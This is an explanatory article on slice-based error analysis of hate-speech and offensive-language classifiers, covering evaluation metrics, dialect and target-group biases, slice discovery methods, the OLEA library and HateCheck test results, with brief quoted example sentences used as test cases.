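# Slice-based error analysis of offensive-language classifiers

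## What a single score hides

Slice-based error analysis is a way to evaluate classifiers that detect hateful or offensive language. The usual evaluation runs a classifier over a test set and reports one aggregate score, such as accuracy or F1. Slice-based analysis divides the same test set by some property of the texts, such as the group a post attacks or whether it contains a slur, and scores each slice separately. A classifier with a good aggregate score may still fail on most of one slice. Platforms use these classifiers to moderate content, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse there is, so such a failure affects both moderation and research.

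### From a text to a label

Most classifiers first give a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated likelihood that the text is abusive. They then flag the text if its score reaches a threshold. Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns percentages for several attributes, including "identity attack". *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of test cases for hate speech detectors, converted the identity attack percentage into a label with a cutoff of 50 percent.

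An error rate describes a classifier at one threshold, and a different threshold would give different errors. Google's course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.51 and 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5 both count as spam, but at 0.95 only the second does. The obvious threshold, 0.5, is a poor choice, according to the page, when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when one class is much rarer, as hate speech is. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more abuse, and a lower one does the reverse. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on a representative day of tweets and found no threshold that caught most of the hate without also flagging a great many harmless posts. They also prompted GPT-5.1, a large language model,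 which returned only a 1 or 0, so there was no threshold to adjust. It caught much of the hate, but most of what it flagged was not hateful.

### Offensive language and hate speech

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and national or ethnic origin. Offensive language is a looser notion. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave annotators three labels: hateful, offensive and neutral. The offensive label covers insults, threats and profanity that do not attack anyone over a protected characteristic. Under this scheme, "I hate women" is hateful and "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is offensive.

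Usage of the term "offensive language" varies. *Tool and Infrastructure for Offensive Language Error Analysis (OLEA) in English* (Grace, Seabrum and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software library for this kind of analysis, uses it to cover both hate speech and insults. An offensive-language classifier may therefore be meant to detect either one, and what counts as a mistake depends on which. Flagging "You make me sick", addressed to one person with no group in view, is an error for a hate speech detector but correct for an insult detector.

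The boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts causes trouble in practice because merely offensive posts are common. In the *HateDay* sample, they outnumbered hateful posts everywhere, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. They were also the largest source of false flags in the 2026 study of the same day's tweets, making up 38 percent of the posts that classifiers ranked in the top 0.5 percent for hatefulness.

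### The basic metrics

Suppose a test set holds 100 posts. According to the gold labels, the labels that the test set treats as correct, 20 are offensive and 80 are acceptable. A classifier flags 25 posts and is right about 15 of them. The confusion matrix sorts the posts into four outcomes:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive (20)** | 15 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| **Acceptable (80)** | 10 false positives | 70 true negatives |

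All the common metrics are calculated from these four counts. The formulas below follow *Metrics and scoring* in the documentation for scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all posts with the right label | (15 + 70) / 100 | 0.850 |
| Recall | share of offensive posts that the classifier flags | 15 / 20 | 0.750 |
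| Specificity | share of acceptable posts that it passes | 70 / 80 | 0.875 |
| Precision | share of flagged posts that are offensive | 15 / 25 | 0.600 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and specificity | (0.750 + 0.875) / 2 | 0.813 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.600 × 0.750 / (0.600 + 0.750) | 0.667 |
| Macro F1 | mean of the F1 scores of the two classes | (0.667 + 0.903) / 2 | 0.785 |

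The classifier here misses 25 percent of offensive posts (its false negative rate, or one minus recall) and flags 12.5 percent of acceptable posts (its false positive rate, or one minus specificity).

Accuracy is the easiest of these scores to inflate. A classifier that never flags anything would be 80 percent accurate on the example, with a recall of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. On real tweets, 0.29 percent of which were hateful in the 2026 study, the same classifier would be 99.7 percent accurate. Its F1 would be zero in both cases, which reveals the failure, but F1 leaves out true negatives and shifts with prevalence, the share of offensive posts in the set.

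Two different formulas are also both called macro F1. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) contrasts the version in the table with another that first averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example the second version gives almost the same score, 0.789, but in extreme cases the two can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz also points out that no metric can be perfect, since reducing the whole matrix to one number loses information. For example, Grace and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.639 for a RoBERTa model, a pre-trained language model that its developers had tuned to detect offensive posts. That score doesn't show that the model caught 80 percent of the offensive tweets but wrongly flagged half of the inoffensive ones.

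### A failure inside a good score

A confusion matrix separates false positives from false negatives but still pools all kinds of posts. A slice is a set of test posts that share a stated property and are scored separately. The property can be anything a researcher can record about a text. Grace and colleagues, for instance, compare posts with and without slurs.

Some invented numbers show why this is worth doing. A test set has 900 ordinary posts and 100 posts with a reclaimed slur, meaning a slur that members of the group it was coined against use without hostility. The classifier labels 95 percent of the ordinary posts correctly and 20 percent of the reclaimed slurs:

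0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

The classifier gets 87.5 percent of the thousand posts right, yet it wrongly flags 80 of the 100 reclaimed slurs. Aggregate accuracy is the average of the slice accuracies, weighted by size, so a slice with a tenth of the posts can change it by at most ten points. Here it would be 85.5 percent if the classifier got every reclaimed slur wrong and 95.5 percent if it got every one right. If the thousand posts included only ten reclaimed slurs, the aggregate would rise to about 94 percent even though the classifier handled them no better. A second classifier that got 88 percent of the ordinary posts and 83 percent of the reclaimed slurs right would also score 87.5 percent overall, so aggregate accuracy can't distinguish the two. Balanced accuracy and macro F1 don't solve this, because they give equal weight to the two classes but not to the slices within a class,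 and the reclaimed slurs are in the same class as all the other acceptable posts.

Published results show the same pattern. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Their best model reached an overall F1 of 0.90. On hate speech, which made up only 5 percent of the tweets, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. The model therefore missed almost 40 percent of the hate speech. If the three classes had counted equally, the overall score could not have exceeded 0.84 even with perfect results on the other two, so the 0.90 must be due in good part to the large number of tweets that were offensive but not hate speech.

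Newer models score higher overall but still perform unevenly across groups. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label machine-written texts about 34 identity groups. The model's F1 was 0.865 overall, but 0.754 on texts about Asian people and 0.959 on texts about Christians. Some of that spread may come from differences in prevalence. Prevalence cannot explain the gaps in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which tested four language models on sentences that differ only in the group they name. All four exceeded 0.95 balanced accuracy, but two missed hate against women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

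Differences between groups can be larger than differences between models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. The average AUC across eight models was 0.69 for hate against LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for hate against women, where 0.5 is no better than chance. That gap of 0.12 was wider than the 0.08 gap between the best and second-best Qwen models.

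### Who bears the errors

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though different mistakes affect different people. Missed abuse stays online, where the people it attacks can see it. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues cite research that links exposure to online hate with worse mental health and with violence, including attacks on refugees in Germany and the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. A classifier can have good overall recall and still miss hate against one group more often than hate against others, which leaves that group less protected.

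False flags do a different harm, often to the same people. Those who use reclaimed slurs are by definition members of the groups the slurs were coined against, so a classifier that flags their posts penalises, as Röttger and colleagues put it, "the very communities that are commonly targeted by hate speech". Classifiers also wrongly flag counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hate in order to oppose it. Davidson and colleagues' model misclassified a tweet by a gay man who was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a leading role, apparently because it contained the words "gay" and "queer". A moderation system that acts on such flags silences people it is supposed to protect. These posts are rare in a general test set, so errors on them barely change the aggregate score.

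### Why held-out scores flatter a model

Developers usually train a classifier on most of a collection of labelled posts and test it on the rest. Although the classifier has never seen the test posts, they share a source, a sampling method and a set of annotators with the training posts, so whatever is missing from one part of the collection is also missing from the other.

Davidson and colleagues built their collection by searching Twitter for words from a lexicon of hate terms, so hate that uses none of those words could not enter the training or test data. A model trained on such a collection can score well on held-out posts by relying largely on a crude rule about which words signal hate. There is a hint of this in their own error analysis, where most of the hateful tweets that the model classified as harmless contained no slurs or curse words. Röttger and colleagues trained one BERT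 model, a standard language model of the time, on this collection and another on a second Twitter dataset. The macro F1 scores on held-out posts were 70.8 and 70.3 percent, but accuracy on reclaimed slurs was only 39.5 and 33.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Scores also tend to fall when a model is tested on a dataset other than its own. Grace and colleagues report that the F1 of their RoBERTa model fell from 0.78 on its own dataset to 0.62 on HateCheck, and that of a second model, HateXplain, fell from 0.69 to 0.37. *PersonaHate* (2026) still lists this drop among the common failings of hate speech detectors. An outside test loses its value if the model has trained on it. *HateBench* (2025), the study that Becker and colleagues re-ran, reports an F1 of 0.999 for OpenAI's Moderation service on HateCheck and suggests that the service may have been trained on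 those cases.

*HateDay* reports the steepest fall. Across models and languages, average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, had a mean of 87.2 percent on HateCheck, 40 percent on academic datasets and 9.4 percent on a representative day of tweets. Part of this fall reflects the rarity of real hate rather than a weaker classifier, because random guessing earns an average precision equal to the share of hateful texts. That share is 69 percent in the English HateCheck but under 1 percent, on average, in the tweets. Even so, 9.4 percent is a poor result for automatic moderation, and one that is hard to predict from a score on a curated dataset.

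### The order of work

A slice analysis starts with choosing the slices, because the average hides any failure that no slice isolates. Each slice then needs labelled cases. Researchers can write them, as for HateCheck, or annotate real posts, as for COLD, the Complex Offensive Language Dataset. They then score the classifier on each slice and judge whether a gap between slices is real or due to chance in a small sample. If the gap is real, they look for its cause, which may be the group's name, the wording around it, or an incorrect gold label. Analysts can use these steps to audit commercial services and safety models from the outside, one target group at a time. The last step is to repair the classifier and recheck it on every slice and on real posts, because training data that fixes one weakness can introduce another.

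## Choosing the slices and labelling the data

An analyst usually picks a slice to check for a mistake the classifier might be making. Six properties cover most of the mistakes analysts check for.

| Property | Example of a slice | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Target identity | attacks on disabled people | missed abuse of a group that is rare in the training data |
| Kind of expression | hateful posts without slurs or profanity | reliance on vocabulary |
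| Author's dialect | harmless posts in African American English | false flags on ordinary speech |
| A given word | harmless posts containing "gay" | a false association between the word and abuse |
| Text length | posts under ten words | trouble with missing context, or use of length as a cue |
| Language | hateful posts in Arabic | weak detection outside English |

A classifier can falsely associate a harmless word with toxicity. In a well-known example, Dixon and colleagues tested Perspective in 2018 and got high toxicity scores for harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", because words like "gay" had appeared too often in the toxic part of the training data (recounted in Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*).

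Slicing by length can be useful because length can correlate with the label. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), a set of 14,100 English tweets, in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, found that its offensive training tweets averaged 24.9 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and its inoffensive ones 21.9. In the test set the inoffensive tweets were longer, though the difference was not statistically significant. A classifier that had learned to treat length as a sign of offence would make errors on the test set, and slicing by length would reveal them.

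For language, the evidence is recent and the gaps are large. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on HateCheck and its counterparts in ten other languages. One of the five was the larger of two versions of Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen requests to chatbots. It missed 8.6 percent of implicit hate in English, 63.4 percent in Arabic and 77.1 percent in Hindi written in Latin script. It also flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, so a comparison of false positives alone would have made Hindi speakers look the best served. (Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems.)

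### The group attacked, the group mentioned and the author's group

A slice "by group" can contain posts that attack a group, posts that only mention it, or posts written by its members. For example, if a Muslim woman posts "My boss called immigrants parasites today and nobody objected," her post mentions immigrants without attacking them, and nothing in the text reveals that she is Muslim or a woman. The errors to look for are missed abuse in the first kind of slice, false flags in the second, and usually false flags in the third.

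Datasets often don't separate the first two. HateCheck has a single column for the group that a case targets or refers to. In CivilComments, a large set of public comments on news sites, crowd workers recorded which groups each comment refers to. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, tested a toxicity classifier on 6,000 of these comments. The classifier was 93.5 percent accurate overall but 75 percent accurate on comments that mention Black people. The lower accuracy could come from missed toxic comments, false flags on harmless ones, or both. Splitting the slice by gold label separates the two kinds of error, but it doesn't isolate attacks on Black people, because a toxic comment that mentions them may attack someone else.

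OLID's annotators recorded whether an offensive tweet targets an individual, a group or something else, but not which group. People who share a political affiliation count as a group, so an insult to liberals is labelled as group-targeted even though it is not hate speech under Röttger and colleagues' definition.

The author's group is the hardest to establish. One approach is to look for posts in which people disclose it. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) used comments that annotators had marked for such disclosure. It found that Perspective, which was 92 percent accurate, was disproportionately likely to misclassify comments as toxic if they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation was weak (0.12) but clearly above zero. Disclosure is better evidence of an author's group than a guess based on style, but people who disclose their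 group usually name it, so the name may cause the false flags, rather than anything else about how the group's members write.

### Slices by the author's dialect

Most work on the author's group has used dialect as a stand-in, and most of that concerns African American English. It began with a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. According to a summary by Sabadin and colleagues, the study found that markers of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets, and that models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem lay in the gold labels.

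In an audit published the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained one simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and ran all five on tweets sorted by dialect. They sorted the tweets with a model by Blodgett and colleagues (2016), who had matched the locations of some 60 million US tweets with census data and learned which words go with which neighbourhoods. The model estimates how much of a text's language fits each of four demographic groups. Davidson and colleagues averaged these estimates over all of a user's tweets and kept users who averaged at least 80 percent for one group, which gave 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets.

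The classifier trained on Davidson's own 2017 collection labelled 17.3 percent of the black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of the white-aligned ones. It labelled 4.9 and 1.9 percent, respectively, as hate speech. Classifiers trained on the other datasets showed smaller gaps, nearly all in the same direction.

These are flagging rates, not error rates, because the tweets had no gold labels for abuse. Some of the gap could reflect differences in how often people use words associated with abuse in the training data. To check this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", the 2017 classifier now labelled the white-aligned ones as hate speech more often (64.5 against 57.8 percent), though it still labelled more of the black-aligned ones as offensive. Among tweets containing "bitch",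 a classifier trained on another dataset labelled 7.4 percent of the black-aligned ones and 2.7 percent of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Differences in word use therefore explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

A dialect slice of posts with gold labels avoids the problem because it gives an actual false positive rate. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) inferred the dialect of tweets in datasets already annotated for hate speech, and cites earlier work in which the false positive rate for African American English reached 46 percent. But the rate is only as reliable as the gold labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist.

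The dialect labels are open to dispute. Some African Americans don't use the dialect, and some people who aren't African American do. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), calls recognising dialect from written text "tricky and contended" and warns that it can become a proxy for race. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used the Blodgett model to estimate dialect for each tweet rather than each user, which gave the model far fewer words to work with than a user's whole history would.

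Later work has found a dialect gap in a newer kind of model, the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during its training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, and found that reward models were about 4 percent less accurate at matching human preferences on the African American Language texts. Pairing is a better design than comparing two separate sets of tweets because the content stays the same. But the study measured preferences, not abuse detection, and Sabadin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still cite the two studies from 2019 for the dialect penalty in moderation.

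### Where slice labels come from

Every text in a slice analysis needs a gold label and a slice label. Errors in the slice labels put texts in the wrong slice, and each way of obtaining these labels has its own typical errors.

Human annotation can capture properties that depend on meaning, but people disagree and overlook things. The first two crowd workers to label each OLID tweet agreed on all three levels only about 60 percent of the time, and a third worker settled the rest. In CivilComments, Yang and colleagues examined 40 comments that their software had placed in a slice and crowd workers had not. They judged that 24 belonged there, including some about "Pride" that no annotator had linked to homosexuality. Annotation is also expensive. They put the cost of having crowd workers label 6,000 comments for one slice at $432.

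Rules that select texts by keyword take almost no work and anyone can inspect them, but they can miss many relevant texts. In a set of hotel reviews, the keyword "location" found only 6 percent of the reviews about location. Yang and colleagues then read 30 percent of that slice and expanded the rule to six search terms, which still found only 65 percent. A rule can also label texts in ways that few readers would. Caselli and colleagues divided OLID's offensive tweets into explicit and implicit ones by whether they contained a slur or profanity, so "damn she is hot af" counts as explicitly offensive. A keyword slice may also collect the most obvious examples, so a classifier that relies on the same keywords will appear to catch more of that kind of abuse than it really does.

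Another classifier can sort the texts into slices. Yang and colleagues' tool, SemSlicer, has a language model answer a question such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" for each text, guided by a few worked examples. Measured against existing slice labels, its best fully automatic version had an average F1 of 85 percent on HateCheck but only 57 percent on CivilComments, at about $1.69 a slice. This was accurate enough to be useful, since across 26 slices in four datasets, SemSlicer identified all seven on which the tested classifiers did worse than average, with one false alarm. Newer models should label more accurately, but the main danger remains that the slicing model and the classifier under test may miss the same things. If neither recognises a coded name for a group, attacks that use the name are left out of the slice, and the classifier's score on that slice looks better than it should.

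Building sentences from templates, the main method of HateCheck, avoids labelling, because whoever fills the blank in a sentence with "disabled people" knows which slice it belongs to. However, the sentences are less realistic. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) criticise template-based test sets as weakly aligned with real use and poorly suited to auditing systems and language that change over time.

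These methods combine well. A rule or a model can gather candidates with little effort, and people can then check a sample of them. They should also check a sample of the texts that the rule or model left out, to learn what it missed.

### Intersections

A classifier may do well on abuse of women and on abuse of Black people but still miss much of the abuse of Black women, which may be a small part of both slices. A separate slice for abuse of Black women can reveal this, but slices quickly become small as more attributes are combined.

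In Yang and colleagues' sample of 6,000 comments, 0.8 percent mention Black people and 2.9 percent mention women, which is about 48 and 174 comments. If the two kinds of mention were independent, the share with both would be

0.008 × 0.029 = 0.00023

or between one and two comments in the whole sample. The true number could be higher, since the topics may go together, but it can't exceed 48. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that finding a slice with an error rate of 20 percent, where the others have 10, takes about 200 cases per slice. At the independent rate, 200 comments that mention Black women would require a collection of some 860,000. Even if every comment about Black people also mentioned women, it would take 25,000. Only some of those comments would be abusive, and the false negative rate depends on the abusive ones alone. OLID's test set runs out sooner still: of its 860 tweets, 78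 target a group of any kind.

Smarter sampling can reduce the number of queries to the classifier without reducing the labelling needed. Hartmann and colleagues measured the gap in AUC between pairs of groups in CivilComments for a classifier that they had deliberately biased. Stratified sampling, which draws from each group separately, took 5,956 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02. Their own method, which picks the comments expected to narrow the estimate most, took 144. But it assumes that every comment already has a gold label and a group label, and it cannot supply comments that the collection lacks.

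Templates can supply any number of cases by filling the blank with "Black women". They will still miss abuse that draws on stereotypes specific to Black women, because sentences written for other groups don't contain those stereotypes. Researchers have to search for real examples of this abuse or ask people who receive it to write some.

### Finding slices automatically

All the slices so far begin with a person's guess. Slice discovery algorithms instead start from the classifier's errors and look for groups among them. *Domino* (2022), which introduced one such algorithm, defines the target as a slice on which average performance is lower than on the remaining texts by more than a chosen margin, ε:

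average performance inside the slice < average performance outside it − ε

One of the two main approaches to choosing slices is to search recorded features, such as target group, length and presence of a slur, for combinations with a high error rate. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) cites Slice Finder and SliceLine as examples for tabular data. This kind of search can find combinations that nobody thought to check, such as short posts about immigrants that contain no slur, but it is limited to the features that someone has recorded.

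The second approach uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each text to its nearest neighbours and give it a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Their algorithm chooses the weights that maximise

Σ *wᵢlᵢ* + λ Σ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*

The first sum is larger when the slice contains texts on which the classifier is badly wrong, since *lᵢ* is its loss on text *i*. The second is larger when the texts in the slice resemble one another, since *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if text *j* is among the nearest neighbours of text *i* and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, and a cap on the total weight keeps the slice small.

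The algorithm found a slice of the toxic comments in CivilComments on which a BERT classifier was 25.2 percent accurate, compared with 61.2 percent on all toxic comments. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the main difference between ten comments from the slice and ten from the toxic comments in general. They then read the comments themselves and agreed with ChatGPT that most in the slice spoke well of minority groups. The classifier had apparently learned to associate praise for minorities with harmless comments. Slicing by a fixed list of target groups would probably not reveal this, because the comments share an attitude rather than a target.

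People can also guide the search. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the algorithm repeatedly selects a comment whose membership of the slice is uncertain, and a person labels it as in or out. On the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, the algorithm could accurately recognise comments in the "female" and "Christian" slices after a few hundred answers. For slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad" or "disagree", recognition improved little with fewer than a thousand. All of these slices were already in the dataset, however, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can label slices with little human effort than that it can discover unknown failures.

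A slice found by an algorithm that searches for errors is a hypothesis and must be tested on a fresh sample. Suppose a test set has 200 comments about a strike and the classifier labels 180 of them correctly. The algorithm may return a slice containing the 20 mistakes and five of the correctly labelled comments. Accuracy in that slice is 20 percent, so a reader could conclude that the classifier fails on comments about the strike, although it is 90 percent accurate on them.

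Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often such conclusions are wrong. They showed 15 computer science students slices of photographs on which an object detector did badly and asked them to describe each failing group. The researchers then gathered new photographs that matched the descriptions. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51 percent named a group on which accuracy was at least 20 points lower. The share was 73 percent for slices from Domino, 49 percent for a second algorithm and 35 percent for random errors. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a slice were no more likely to be right. Three students saw each slice, and for three quarters of the algorithms' slices they did not all describe the same group.

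The study used images, but the selection effect is the same for text. To confirm a discovered slice of comments, the analyst describes it in writing, collects new comments that fit the description without looking at the classifier's output, has people label them, and only then scores the classifier on them.

### Running the analysis in OLEA

OLEA, an open-source Python library by Grace and colleagues, automates the scoring once the texts have slice labels. It works on a table with one row per text and columns for the text, its gold label and any properties to slice by. The COLD and HateCheck datasets come preloaded, and users can add their own.

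The user first runs a classifier on the texts and then submits its predictions with a map from the classifier's labels to the dataset's. For COLD, which marks offensive texts "Y" and others "N", the code looks like this:

```python
cold = COLD()
results = cold.submit(
    batch=cold.data(),
    map={"LABEL_0": "N", "LABEL_1": "Y"},
    predictions=preds)
plot_info, metrics = Generic.analyze_on(results, "Slur")
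```

When a model's labels don't match the test set's, the mapping between them affects which predictions count as errors. The HateXplain model has separate labels for hate speech and offensive language, and Grace and colleagues mapped both to HateCheck's "hateful". Under this mapping, if the model correctly labels an insult to one person as offensive, the prediction counts as a false positive because HateCheck labels the insult non-hateful.

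The last line of the code compares posts with and without slurs. Five functions do this kind of work:

- `analyze_on` scores the classifier separately for each value of a column. The version for COLD uses categories built from its annotations, and the version for HateCheck can slice by kind of expression or target identity.
- `check_anno_agreement` compares texts on which all annotators agreed about offensiveness with texts on which they split, treating agreement as a sign that a text is easy.
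- `aave` scores texts that are likely to be in African American English. It relies on the Blodgett model, with the uncertainties described above.
- `check_substring` compares texts that contain a given string with texts that don't. It matches a spelling, so it cannot separate a reclaimed slur from an attack.
- `str_len_analysis` plots performance by length, in characters or words.

The functions return two tables. One gives precision, recall and F1, with the number of texts used to calculate them. The other gives accuracy for each slice. It can also include a randomly chosen misclassified text from each slice, but this is off by default so that nobody reads hateful posts by accident.

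OLEA has no function for intersections, but `analyze_on` accepts any column of categories, so a user can create a column that combines two properties, such as target identity and presence of a slur. The library is built for English and doesn't correct for annotator bias in the datasets it loads.

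## Testing with written cases: HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues wrote the sentences in HateCheck, one of the two datasets that come with OLEA, instead of collecting real posts. Each sentence tests a classifier on one specific thing. The approach comes from software engineering, where testers often give a program selected inputs and check its outputs without looking at the code. It suits commercial classifiers, whose training data and architecture outsiders usually can't inspect.

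HateCheck groups its test cases by functionality, meaning a kind of expression that a classifier should label correctly. Hate that uses profanity is one functionality, and swearing about a bad day is another. All the cases for a functionality have the same gold label, so they form a single-class slice, on which accuracy equals recall if the cases are hateful and specificity if they are not.

### Choosing what to test

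Röttger and colleagues started with 59 candidate functionalities. Some came from earlier research that had sorted abuse into types and reported the mistakes classifiers make. Others came from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs. Most of these organisations monitor and report online hate, and some support victims or represent groups such as Muslims and LGBT+ people. Few interviewees had a technical background, but most had received online hate themselves.

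The interviews influenced what the tests cover. Counter-speech was the most common concern. One interviewee said that abusers avoid legal trouble by phrasing hate as an opinion or a general statement. HateCheck therefore has separate tests for direct threats, for threats phrased as general statements, such as "We should get rid of immigrants once and for all", and for hate that begins with "I think that".

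Two criteria reduced the list to 29 functionalities. Each had to fit into a single English text, which ruled out hate that depends on an image or on the surrounding conversation. Each also had to allow cases with a clear gold label, which ruled out humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values. HateCheck therefore leaves out many of the posts that human moderators are likely to find hardest.

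Of the 29 functionalities, 18 cover kinds of hate, including insults, dehumanisation, threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question, and five kinds of altered spelling, such as leaving out letters or replacing them with numbers. The other 11 cover non-hateful content, including reclaimed slurs, counter-speech, neutral and positive statements about a group, and abuse of targets outside the definition of hate speech, such as cauliflower, capitalists or a single person.

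### Minimal contrasts

Each non-hateful case is a slightly altered version of a hateful one. For example, "I hate immigrants" belongs to a test of explicit hate, and "I love immigrants" to a test of positive statements. A classifier that flags every mention of immigrants gets only the first sentence right, and one that flags nothing gets only the second right, so a classifier has to respond to the verb to get both right.

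A classifier could label that pair correctly just by responding to the word "hate", so other contrasts keep the hateful words and change how they are used.

| Hateful text | Non-hateful contrast | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate immigrants" | "I love immigrants" | flagging the group's name |
| "Immigrants are scum" | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" | flagging a hateful phrase wherever it occurs |
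| a claim that Muslims deserve to die | "No Muslim deserves to die" | ignoring negation |
| a slur as an insult | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched" | flagging a slur in any sense |
| "All immigrants like them are vile" | "All cocktails like these are vile" | ignoring the target |

A score on one side of a contrast means little without the score on the other. For example, a classifier may have high recall on threats because it recognises them or because it flags nearly everything.

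### Templates and gold labels

Röttger and colleagues generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates, filling the blanks with slurs or with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They wrote another 406 cases individually. For most groups, they used the two or three slurs that users of Hatebase, a crowd-sourced lexicon, had logged most often. They also asked acquaintances from the relevant groups whether the cases with reclaimed slurs were realistic, and the acquaintances said they all were.

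Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five assigned to each case. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 68 percent of the cases were hateful, so two people who labelled at random in that proportion would agree about 56 percent of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). A kappa of 0.93 therefore means that pairs of annotators agreed roughly 97 percent of the time.

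At least four of the five annotators confirmed the intended label on all but 22 cases. The team removed those 22 and every other case from the same templates, because removing only the 22 would have left fewer cases about some groups than about others. In total, they removed 173 cases and kept 3,728, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

The agreement is high partly because the team had excluded contentious topics. Even so, it means a classifier's mistakes on HateCheck are hard to blame on ambiguous texts.

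### Four early classifiers

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were the BERT models from the discussion of held-out scores above, one trained on Davidson's 2017 collection and the other on nearly 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. The third was Perspective, and the fourth was SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool from Two Hat. SiftNinja grades hate as absent, mild, bad or severe, and the team counted every grade except "absent" as hateful.

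The table gives the percentage of cases that each classifier labelled correctly, for all cases and for some of the 29 functionalities.

| Cases | Gold label | Number | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | both | 3,728 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| All hateful | hateful | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful | non-hateful | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
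| Explicit strong dislike | hateful | 140 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implicit derogation | hateful | 140 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Slurs | hateful | 144 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | non-hateful | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Profanity in hate | hateful | 140 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Other profanity | non-hateful | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | non-hateful | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
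| Positive statements about a group | non-hateful | 189 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | non-hateful | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Extra spaces between letters | hateful | 173 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |

A classifier that flagged every case as hateful would be 68.8 percent accurate, which is better than three of the four classifiers tested. Perspective had the highest overall accuracy, but it flagged more than half of the non-hateful cases.

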